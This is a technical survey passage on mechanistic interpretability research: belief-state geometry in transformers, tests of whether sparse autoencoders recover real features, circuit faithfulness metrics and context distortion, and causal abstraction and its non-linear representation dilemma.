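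When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative. At x = 0.5, for example, the process changes state at every step, so an "A" one step ago is evidence against state A now. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot compute this sum, but two heads that write in opposite directions can. Transformers with one head predicted worse and represented the beliefs incompletely, while those with two heads learned the predicted arrangement.

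However, the embeddings at the first two positions pointed the opposite way from the prediction, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why. The match was best when each state printed its own symbol between 20% and 60% of the time and worse outside that range, including at the 85% used in the original experiment. They also did not derive the bending that the MLP performs.

### Fixed in advance or fitted afterwards

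An advance prediction is stronger evidence than a later explanation mainly because researchers have less room to adjust it to fit the data. The transition table of Mess3 determines every point of the fractal before anyone trains a network, and the regression can rotate, stretch and flatten the activations but cannot change the fractal. Modell and colleagues had more freedom in explaining how GPT-2 represents years, because they chose their logarithmic scale after seeing the data.

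Most work combines prediction with explanation after the fact. Piotrowski and colleagues built their theory around a decay in attention weights that they had already observed, so the decay is weak evidence for the theory. The directions of the vectors that the attention head adds, and the need for a second head, followed from the theory and are better evidence for it.

Predicting a representation before looking for it favors a theory over its rivals only if the rivals predict something different. For Mess3, the idea that a network merely tracks next-symbol probabilities leads to much the same fractal as the idea that it tracks beliefs about hidden states, so finding the fractal cannot decide between them.

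Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, compared two predictions about how a network would represent five three-state processes running side by side. They merged the processes' five symbols into one token from a vocabulary of 432, so the tokens did not show that there were five parts. The network could track one joint belief over all 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, which takes 242 dimensions, or five separate beliefs, which take 5 × 2 = 10. Both are equally accurate because the processes are independent.

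After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. By the same measure, the separate beliefs would need 10 dimensions and the joint belief would need 135. The five parts occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, with some overlap.

The output layer may partly explain this result, because it works with logarithms of probabilities. For independent processes, the logarithm of a token's probability is a sum of five terms, one per process, so the output layer needs at most 12 dimensions whichever way the network tracks beliefs. A noisy version of the experiment is a better test. Shai's group replaced some tokens with random ones, which links the five beliefs, because an observer cannot tell whether a given token is genuine. Tracking the beliefs separately then loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred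 training steps, and with heavier noise they later expanded again. In all these processes, however, each belief matches one set of next-symbol probabilities, so the experiment compares two arrangements of the information and does not show that the information is a belief.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the prediction to processes that respond to each other's symbols. Linear probes recovered the belief about each process with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing one belief with another moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those that the new belief implies, although this did not work for every process they tried. The theory also predicts that hiding one process's symbols makes the other harder to represent, raising the number of dimensions from 8 to about 22. In the trained networks, the number rose from 16 to 27 on average, so it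 increased as predicted, but both values were higher than predicted.

### Language models

Nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text, and infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences. Representing beliefs about even a realistic board game would take more dimensions than a network has, so a language model would have to compress its beliefs, and the theory does not predict how.

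One way around this is to prompt a model with symbols from a known process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave six open language models 20,000 symbols at a time from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. These figures overstate the support for the theory, because for most families of processes the probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences without the longer-range structure. The part of the fit that next-symbol probabilities alone cannot explain is better evidence. It was zero for Mess3, as it must be, positive for two other families, and mixed for a fourth.

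Balcells and colleagues also replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the models' predictions moved to roughly what the new beliefs imply. Substituting random beliefs did not have this effect. However, the change may have worked through the part of the belief that determines the next symbol. They had also chosen processes with low randomness and distinctive belief shapes, and some settings they did not select showed no surplus over the simpler sequences.

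*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that a language model represents its beliefs about the mean and spread of a distribution on smooth, curved surfaces.

Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether language models track two timings separately in readable sentences. Their documents switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. In ten language models, they found a plane in activation space for the time since each kind of switch. Removing the language plane destroyed 84% of a probe's signal about language switches and 3% of its signal about topic switches. But the planes were about 54 degrees apart instead of perpendicular. Moving an activation along the language plane changed the probe's output without consistently changing which language the model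 predicted next.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a random process in prose by steering Gemma 2 2B as it wrote. The steering used one of eight unrelated directions at a time, and switched between them at random but only to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text represented beliefs about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. A control trained on text where the steering could switch to any direction reached 0.41, so knowledge of the ring added little.

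The eight states seemed to form a ring in the activations, in the right order. Jerpelea recognised that this could be an artefact, because activations keep traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and those traces alone would produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change of direction, the ring disappeared from the two main axes. Jerpelea still found a ring with a fit designed to look for one. It accounted for 38% of the variance among the states, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the controls, the true order did not stand out.

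Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma 2 9B's activations on web text for triangles and tetrahedra, without planting any in advance. Levinson grouped the directions from a sparse autoencoder and kept 13 promising groups. If such a shape represents a belief, a position inside it should predict the next token better than any single direction in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. The one group that also responded well to steering seemed to distinguish first, second and third person, but its steering score was 0.42 and a random group reached 0.36. Researchers can compare every point of the Mess3 triangle with the correct belief, but they have no correct belief to compare with for grammatical person in web text.

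## Tests of whether sparse autoencoders recover real features

Levinson's triangles, the Golden Gate Bridge entry in Claude 3 Sonnet and the circles that Engels and colleagues found all came from sparse autoencoder dictionaries. If the dictionaries have little to do with what the networks represent, these findings need other support. Since nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers have tested the method indirectly, for example by applying it to untrained networks or by running it twice to see whether the results match. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and found that their differing assumptions and evaluations make it hard to say how well the method works.

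### How the training works and what it assumes

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of entries z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation by adding up dictionary directions:

z = f(Wx + b), x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + c.

Here d₁ to d_m are the directions, usually of length 1, and m is typically 8 to 64 times the number of dimensions of x. Training adjusts the directions, W, b and c to minimise

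‖x − x′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m),

averaged over hundreds of millions of tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and a larger λ gives fewer active entries but a worse reconstruction. The main variants differ in the function f:

- ReLU sets negative entries to zero and leaves the rest of the sparsity to the penalty.
- TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty.
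- JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that training learns for that entry.

Sparse autoencoders assume that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. Researchers who treat the dictionary entries as the model's features also assume that one dictionary fits the data best. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence usually supports only the weaker claim that the autoencoder has found *a* sparse set of directions that rebuilds the data well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together, no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

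The assumption that there is a single best dictionary can fail. For example, suppose the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has room for four directions. Dictionary A has directions for January, April, July and October, and dictionary B has directions for February, May, August and November.

| Month | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1 × January | 0.87 × February + 0.5 × November |
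| February | 0.87 × January + 0.5 × April | 1 × February |
| March | 0.5 × January + 0.87 × April | 0.87 × February + 0.5 × May |

The same pattern repeats for the rest of the year. Both dictionaries rebuild every month exactly with at most two active entries, which a ReLU encoder can find by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction. Rotating the circle by one month turns A into B, so if the months are equally common, the two have the same error and the same penalty for any λ. A third dictionary that starts at March does equally well. More data about months would not favor any of the three, so the result would depend on the random starting weights.

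### Training twice on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the starting weights matter. They trained two sparse autoencoders, each with a dictionary of about 32,000 entries, on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because the entries have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other so as to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder weights and the decoder directions, and counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

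By this measure, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Agreement fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training.

Many of the unshared entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other dictionary seemed to respond to single characters inside longer words. Unshared entries may therefore be real features, with each run finding a different part of a larger set. But the result makes it less likely that a dictionary lists everything a model represents, and someone would need a complete list to verify, say, that a model has no feature for deceiving its users.

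Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, replied that better training choices can produce much more agreement. They trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 entries on a middle layer of the same model, and matched entries had an average similarity of 0.80. The average was 0.51 for entries active at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most common ones. A language model compared automatically written descriptions of matched entries and rated their closeness in meaning at 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58, and at 4.1 or below for less similar pairs.

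The two studies are hard to compare because one reports an average similarity and the other reports the share of entries above a threshold. About 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs had a similarity above 0.58, which suggests more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found. However, Song and colleagues used a dictionary half the size and, for each type of autoencoder, reported the settings that gave the most agreement. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement among ReLU autoencoders than among TopK ones, while Song and colleagues found the reverse.

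Song and colleagues' experiments with known features show that two dictionaries can disagree even when both have found nearly all the features. When they gave an autoencoder 160 entries for 80 true features, its entries matched the true features with a similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. With spare entries, several can represent the same feature, and different runs use different ones. With 80 entries for 800 features, the similarity was 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 between runs.

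Song and colleagues also adapted an older theorem to explain why TopK autoencoders can agree. If no two different lists with at most k active entries produce the same activation, then two dictionaries that exactly rebuild a sufficiently varied set of data must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their entries. The theorem guarantees this for a set of k × C(m, k)² examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries out of m. For 16,384 entries with only ten active, that is about 10⁷² examples, far more than the 500 million tokens they trained on. The theorem therefore shows that agreement is possible in principle, but it cannot account for the agreement score of 0.80.

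### Networks that have learned nothing

A different control is to run the method on a network with no learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In some copies they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input.

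"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" scored each dictionary with a standard automated test. A language model first writes a description of the text that activates a dictionary entry. In a second call, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and judges which marks fit the description. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers. Scores were close to chance on a further control in which every token received a fresh random vector each time it appeared, so the test does not give high scores to every dictionary.

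A likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about its input. For example, every percent sign enters the network as the same vector, so the activations at percent signs resemble one another, and an entry that responds to them is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how many different tokens activated each entry. Entries in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while entries in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect if those networks had learned more abstract features.

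A high score is therefore poor evidence that an entry reflects something the network learned. Heap and colleagues say their result does not rule out that dictionaries for trained models contain more than those for random ones. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had reported that such scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. In a 2024 study of chess-playing networks, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, while most words and concepts in text are rare.

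Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but randomised parts of the autoencoder. They fixed the dictionary directions at random values in one version and the encoder weights in another. In a third, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. They tested these versions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for finding entries that match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour. Explained variance differed more, at 0.79 against 0.85.

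The third version is less random than it sounds. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so training can freely set a perpendicular component of up to 0.6 of the direction's length. The good scores may mean that many quite different dictionaries can fit the same activations, rather than that training the directions is useless. Either way, the scores cannot show that a particular dictionary is the right one.

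Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. Each 100-dimensional activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and each autoencoder had exactly 3,200 entries. Three of the four types, including JumpReLU, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. For one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a similarity above 0.8 with any entry. TopK recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, almost all of them the most common directions. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction was a poor indicator of recovery in this test.

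### Conditions under which recovery is provable

Researchers had used sparse autoencoders for years before anyone worked out when they should succeed. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the toy models of superposition and assumes that features are independent and equally rare, that overlaps between feature directions are zero or negative, and that the autoencoder has at least as many entries as there are features.

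In general, the best autoencoder under these assumptions does not recover the features. For example, three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 might be stored in two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions along one axis. Those two partly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the autoencoder estimates the three strengths as 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It ranks the second feature, which is the strongest, below the first, which is the weakest, and misses the third entirely.

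Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears as the features become extremely rare, because two features are then almost never active together and the ReLU removes the negative interference. If the number of entries also equals the number of features, the solution is unique up to the order of the entries.

Real text does not fit the assumptions well. Words are not independent, and the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia gave related words directions with positive overlaps. Cui and colleagues checked recovery only on artificial data, with up to 200 features in 20 dimensions. Their experiments on Pythia 160M tested a modified training loss, not the assumptions. The new loss raised interpretability scores by 3.8 percentage points on average, but Heap and colleagues found that kind of score unreliable.

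### The same dictionary with different active entries

Two runs can learn similar dictionaries but activate their entries differently. In the example of the months, we can pair January in dictionary A with February in B, April with May, and so on. Every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.87, which looks like good agreement, but the two dictionaries activate exactly the same pairs in only four months of the year. The number of pairs active in both dictionaries, divided by the number active in at least one, averages 0.67 over the year.

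Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M from different starting weights. The two dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.81, close to Song and colleagues' figure, but the overlap in active entries was only 0.40. This low overlap matters to anyone who uses a dictionary to identify which features are present in a text.

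Nelson and colleagues also prove that two sparse autoencoders with identical dictionaries can use different entries for the same activation. Consider a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, and also about 0.75 times the sum of the last two. A TopK encoder limited to two entries can choose either pair without reconstruction error.

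To rule out such cases, they use a condition on the dictionary D. For every list z that combines entries active in two typical inputs,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where δ is a small number. This says that the decoder approximately preserves lengths, so directions that the data use together must be nearly perpendicular. The four directions above fail badly. The list z = (1, 1, −0.75, −0.75) is far from zero, but Dz is zero, so δ would have to be at least 1. Compressed sensing traditionally imposes the condition on every possible combination of k entries, which nobody can check for a dictionary with thousands of entries. Nelson and colleagues impose it only on combinations that occur in the data, so they can estimate how nearly it holds.

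Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders that satisfy this condition and reconstruct almost every input with small error must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the active entries. The difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem also assumes that no two entries always occur together and that the strengths of active entries vary enough. After a conference accepted the paper, they translated the proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and found that their original assumption about varying strengths was too weak. They strengthened it and repaired the proof.

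Measurements by Nelson and colleagues suggest that existing autoencoders are far from the conditions of the theorem. On Pythia, the average squared deviation from exact length preservation was 0.18, which implies a δ of at least about 0.43 for the combinations they examined. The reconstruction error was also well above zero. Allowing negative entries raised the overlap in active entries from 0.40 to 0.63. Adding a training penalty that enforces the length condition then lowered the deviation to 0.11, but the overlap fell to 0.53. In an image model, the same penalty increased the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59. They attribute most of the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of optimising the autoencoders.

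### What the training objective prefers

Cui and colleagues assume that the activations are sums of a few sparse features, and their results may not apply if this is false. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) makes no assumption about the data. It derives conditions that a dictionary must meet to minimise the reconstruction error plus the activity penalty, whatever the activations are. Roughly, while one entry is inactive, the others must still take values across much of their range. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains an entry that is active only when some other entry is.

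When concepts form a hierarchy, a sparse autoencoder's activity penalty can favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose a network represents a dog as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the dog is a labrador. The correct dictionary has a "dog" entry and a "labrador" entry, and it describes a labrador as 1 of each, for a total activity of 2. Another dictionary has an entry for dogs other than labradors, (1, 0), and an entry for labradors, (0.71, 0.71). It rebuilds the labrador equally well with a single active entry of strength 1.41, so the penalty favours it.

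This explains two puzzling observations. As dictionaries grow, a general entry such as "mathematics" often splits into narrower ones such as "geometry" and "topology". And an entry for "words starting with S" may stay inactive for the word "short" if "short" has its own entry. Neither shows that the network lacks the general concept, because the training objective would produce both effects even if the network had it.

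Dorrell also shows that, with enough entries, a dictionary can reach the lowest possible loss by giving each datapoint its own direction. In the months example, a dictionary with one entry per month has an average activity of 1, compared with 1.24 for the four-entry dictionaries, and its reconstruction is equally exact. A large dictionary would therefore tend to break the circle into twelve unrelated entries, whether or not the network treats it as a circle.

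Dorrell tested a pairwise version of the condition on an existing ReLU autoencoder for GPT-2 small. None of the 14 million pairs formed by 3,700 frequently active dictionary entries violated it on the kind of text used for training, or on English Wikipedia. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and became more common as Dorrell applied the dictionary to layers further from the one it was trained on. The test can warn researchers that a dictionary no longer fits their data. Passing it is evidence that training came close to an optimum, but not that the entries correspond to features of GPT-2. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they do not cover the effects of particular encoders such as TopK.

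### Curved features cut into patches

If a feature is a curve, a sparse autoencoder has to approximate it with a dictionary of straight directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen. In *capture*, a small, fixed group of entries spans the space that contains the curve and is active everywhere along it. Two perpendicular axes would capture a circle if their activations could be negative. In *shattering*, different entries cover different stretches of the curve, as when each month on a circle of months has its own entry. In *dilution*, many overlapping entries are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

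The first test used artificial activations with 128 dimensions, made from 48 known shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. A TopK autoencoder with 512 entries captured the shapes best when about four entries were active. Fewer active entries led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as years, temperatures, colours and days of the week. They kept only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of the types captured the curves formed by these concepts compactly. When the researchers rebuilt each curve from its best entries, the quality kept improving as they used more entries, well beyond the number of dimensions that the curve occupied. Among the entries for years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, and others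 responded to the decade.

This could partly explain the repeat-training results. If a feature is a curve, different runs can divide it into patches at different places and all be valid, like the dictionaries for the months. Curved features would also explain why steering with a single entry is often unreliable, since pushing far along one patch moves the activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues did not test how much of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose measured comes from curves. Many of the unshared entries, such as the one for Supreme Court citations, have no obvious connection to a continuous concept.

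If an autoencoder splits a curve into patches, researchers can try to regroup the dictionary entries that cover them. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates whether each pair of entries is active together more or less often than expected, given the rest of the dictionary. Patches of one curve rarely occur together, so a strong tendency not to occur together is as informative as a strong tendency to do so. Applied to one of the Llama dictionaries, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without being given those groups in advance. It also found a previously unidentified group that tracks how uncertain measurements are in scientific text. Grouping entries by the similarity of their directions worked much worse. Engels and colleagues had used that approach, which may be one reason their search found so few interpretable shapes.

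Whether a dictionary has cut a curve into pieces or correctly found separate concepts depends on how the model uses the representation. Bhalla and colleagues found that entries in the Llama dictionaries specialised in individual days of the week, which they count as fragments of a continuous ring. The model's output changed smoothly when they moved activations from one day to the next at layer 19, but not when Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2 of the same model. If the ring is actually seven separate points, one entry per day is the correct description, and the autoencoder has recovered the real features.

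## Interventions on circuits, and what they can establish

To find out how a model uses a representation such as the weekday ring, researchers have to change something inside the network and see what happens to the output. Most claims about circuits rest on such experiments.

The usual test of a proposed circuit keeps it running and replaces the signals from the rest of the network. The replacements can be zeros, each component's average over many prompts, or the signals the same components produced on a different prompt (*resampling*). The closer the output stays to the full network's output, the more *faithful* the circuit is.

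### A circuit for choosing between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They measured performance by the logit difference, log(P(right name)/P(wrong name)), which averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

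A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and answering with the one left. Groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small do much the same. *Duplicate-token heads* at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already appeared. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) at the end of the sentence use this signal to make the next group of heads attend less to "John". *Name-mover heads* then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

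Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. To measure a head's direct effect, they recorded what it writes on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, then inserted this into the original run, but only along paths that reach the output without passing through another head. For three late heads, the name movers, this greatly reduced the logit difference. They then looked for heads that influence the name movers, and repeated the search back through the network. The final circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

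Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of the heads outside it with averages. They used averages rather than zeros because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's usual output. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still give later heads the information that a name had appeared twice.

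Faithfulness alone was too weak a test. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. A circuit without these backup heads could match the model on ordinary runs, but not with the name movers disabled in both. They therefore also required that the circuit contain every component the model uses for the task (*completeness*) and none that it does not (*minimality*). Their circuit did better than a simpler faithful one but failed the hardest tests. Their work also explains little about the MLPs, which they left running. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of those together made the model unable to do the task.

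### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Finding 26 heads by hand takes a long time, so researchers have written programs that search for circuits automatically. The programs need a score to choose between candidates, and a common one compares the probabilities p that the whole model gives to each possible next token y with the probabilities q that the circuit gives:

F = −average over prompts of Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

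The score is 0 if the outputs always agree and negative otherwise. It measures how closely the outputs match after the replacement, but the replacement also changes the inputs to the remaining components. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this *context distortion* in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* and ask whether a circuit could score well by handling the altered inputs rather than by reproducing the model's behaviour.

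They compared circuits in pairs of equal size. For each circuit they calculated the score F on 100 prompts. They also tested it on 100 other prompts, always with resampled signals outside the circuit, and counted how often it gave the same answer as the whole model. For one task, which asks for a year later than a given one, they used the share of correct answers instead. They counted an error whenever the circuit that did worse on this test had the higher F.

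Four automatic methods found the circuits. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of each connection from gradients, ACDC prunes connections after testing replacements, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table covers four language-model tasks: the two-names task, the year task, completing Python documentation and completing acronyms. Each entry gives the share of circuit pairs with an error, then the average number of percentage points lost on the yardstick by choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs.

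| Search method | Resampled signals | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

On ten small models with known circuits, the rates with resampling were lower, ranging from 2.5% to 16.2%. With resampling, two other common scores were wrong on 16.4% and 17.6% of the language-model pairs, only slightly better than 18.0% for F.

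To rule out the search methods as the cause, Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping some components of the published circuits for others. On the year task, the error rate among these circuits rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros, which is no better than chance. In the pairs with errors under zeros, the higher-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 points worse. But averages did worse than zeros when the published two-names circuit was compared with altered versions of it, producing errors in 33.9% of pairs, compared with 3.9% for zeros.

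With resampling, most errors were small. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three different replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, EAP-IG's average loss of 1.1 percentage points is about three answers out of 300. Some disagreement between the two measures is also unavoidable because they measure different things. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49, a circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has an almost perfect F of −0.0008 but the wrong answer. A circuit that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has the right answer but a much worse F of −0.49.

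The larger errors under averages and zeros are harder to dismiss, but their interpretation depends on the measure, which also uses resampling. If resampled signals distort a circuit's behaviour too, the circuit that scores better may not be the better account of the model. The known circuits in the ten small models reproduced at least 97% of the answers, which supports the measure. On the Python task, however, the published circuit reproduced only 34%, and circuits from three of the automatic methods did slightly better on average. Geng and colleagues say that matching outputs does not establish that a circuit is the model's actual mechanism.

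To test whether context distortion caused the error, they undid part of the replacement. They chose 100 pairs in which the error was at least half a point and appeared on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections outside the circuits, restoring the whole model's original signals on those connections. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection gave the better circuit the higher score on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

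This supports their explanation, since the circuits did not change. But 50 attempts give many chances to reverse a small difference, so the result has to be compared with how often the same search would reverse a correct ranking. Restored signals may also carry information that the circuit could not have computed. Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new score, and they leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its inputs.

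### Matching a network to an algorithm

A list of components shows where a computation happens, but not what it is. Atticus Geiger and others argue in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that the theory of causal models can make claims about what a network computes precise. Researchers write down a simple algorithm, link its variables to parts of the network, and check whether intervening on the variables and on the linked parts has matching effects.

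Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The objects in each of two pairs are either the same or different, and the task is to judge whether this relation is the same for both pairs. A natural algorithm stores whether the first pair matches in a variable B₁ and whether the second pair matches in a variable B₂, then answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

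Another algorithm always gives the same answers as the first. It computes whether the first pair matches (D₁) and works out the final answer directly from all four objects (D₂), then outputs D₂ and ignores D₁. Observing the answers can't distinguish the two algorithms, but an intervention can. If both pairs match, both algorithms answer "yes". Changing B₁ to "different" changes the first algorithm's answer to "no", while changing D₁ to "different" leaves the second algorithm's answer unchanged.

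For a network, researchers do this by running it on two inputs, a base and a source. They replace the part of the base activation that they have linked to B₁ with the same part from the source, and compare the network's answer with the algorithm's after the corresponding change. The share of cases in which the answers agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. In general, the algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if

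τ(result of L after intervention i) = result of H after intervention ω(i)

for every allowed i, where τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm and ω translates interventions. Researchers can usually test only a sample of inputs, although for some small networks they can replace the sample with a proof.

It matters which translations the definition allows. In a network built by hand, B₁ could be a pair of neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are both zero exactly when x₁ = x₂. Trained networks, however, mix their variables across neurons. In a network trained on the two-pairs task, Geiger and others could not link B₁ and B₂ to separate sets of neurons, but they succeeded after rotating the activation space. *Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation by gradient descent. It rotates the base and source activations, replaces a few of the base's coordinates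 with the source's, rotates back, and adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm's.

### When any algorithm fits

Allowing curved translations seems reasonable because features may not lie along straight directions, but a flexible enough translation can make the algorithm with the ignored variable D₁ look like the one that uses B₁. Suppose B₁ stands for D₁, and B₂ stands for whether D₁ and D₂ agree. Changing B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed then changes both D₁ and D₂. The output changes as the B₁ algorithm requires, but only because D₂ changed.

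Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If there is no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. They also assume that every layer gives each input its own activation and has, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it.

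The proof works because a translation can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the translation can label that activation with the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. A swap can then produce a combination of labels that no real input has, and the translation can map this combination to any activation that makes the network give the required answer.

Such a translation may exist without anyone being able to find it, so they tried to learn one. They used reversible neural networks as translations and tested a simple algorithm for the two-names task on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm records which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. The learned translations reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With an eight-layer translation,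 the algorithm also matched the largest model almost perfectly at every stage of training, although that model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A powerful enough translation can therefore supply computation that the model lacks.

When translations were restricted to rotations, agreement rose during training roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see this as an intuitive reason to favour linear representations, but they could not formalise the argument. The dilemma in the title is that this restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so the method cannot also test it neutrally, but without the restriction a match is meaningless.

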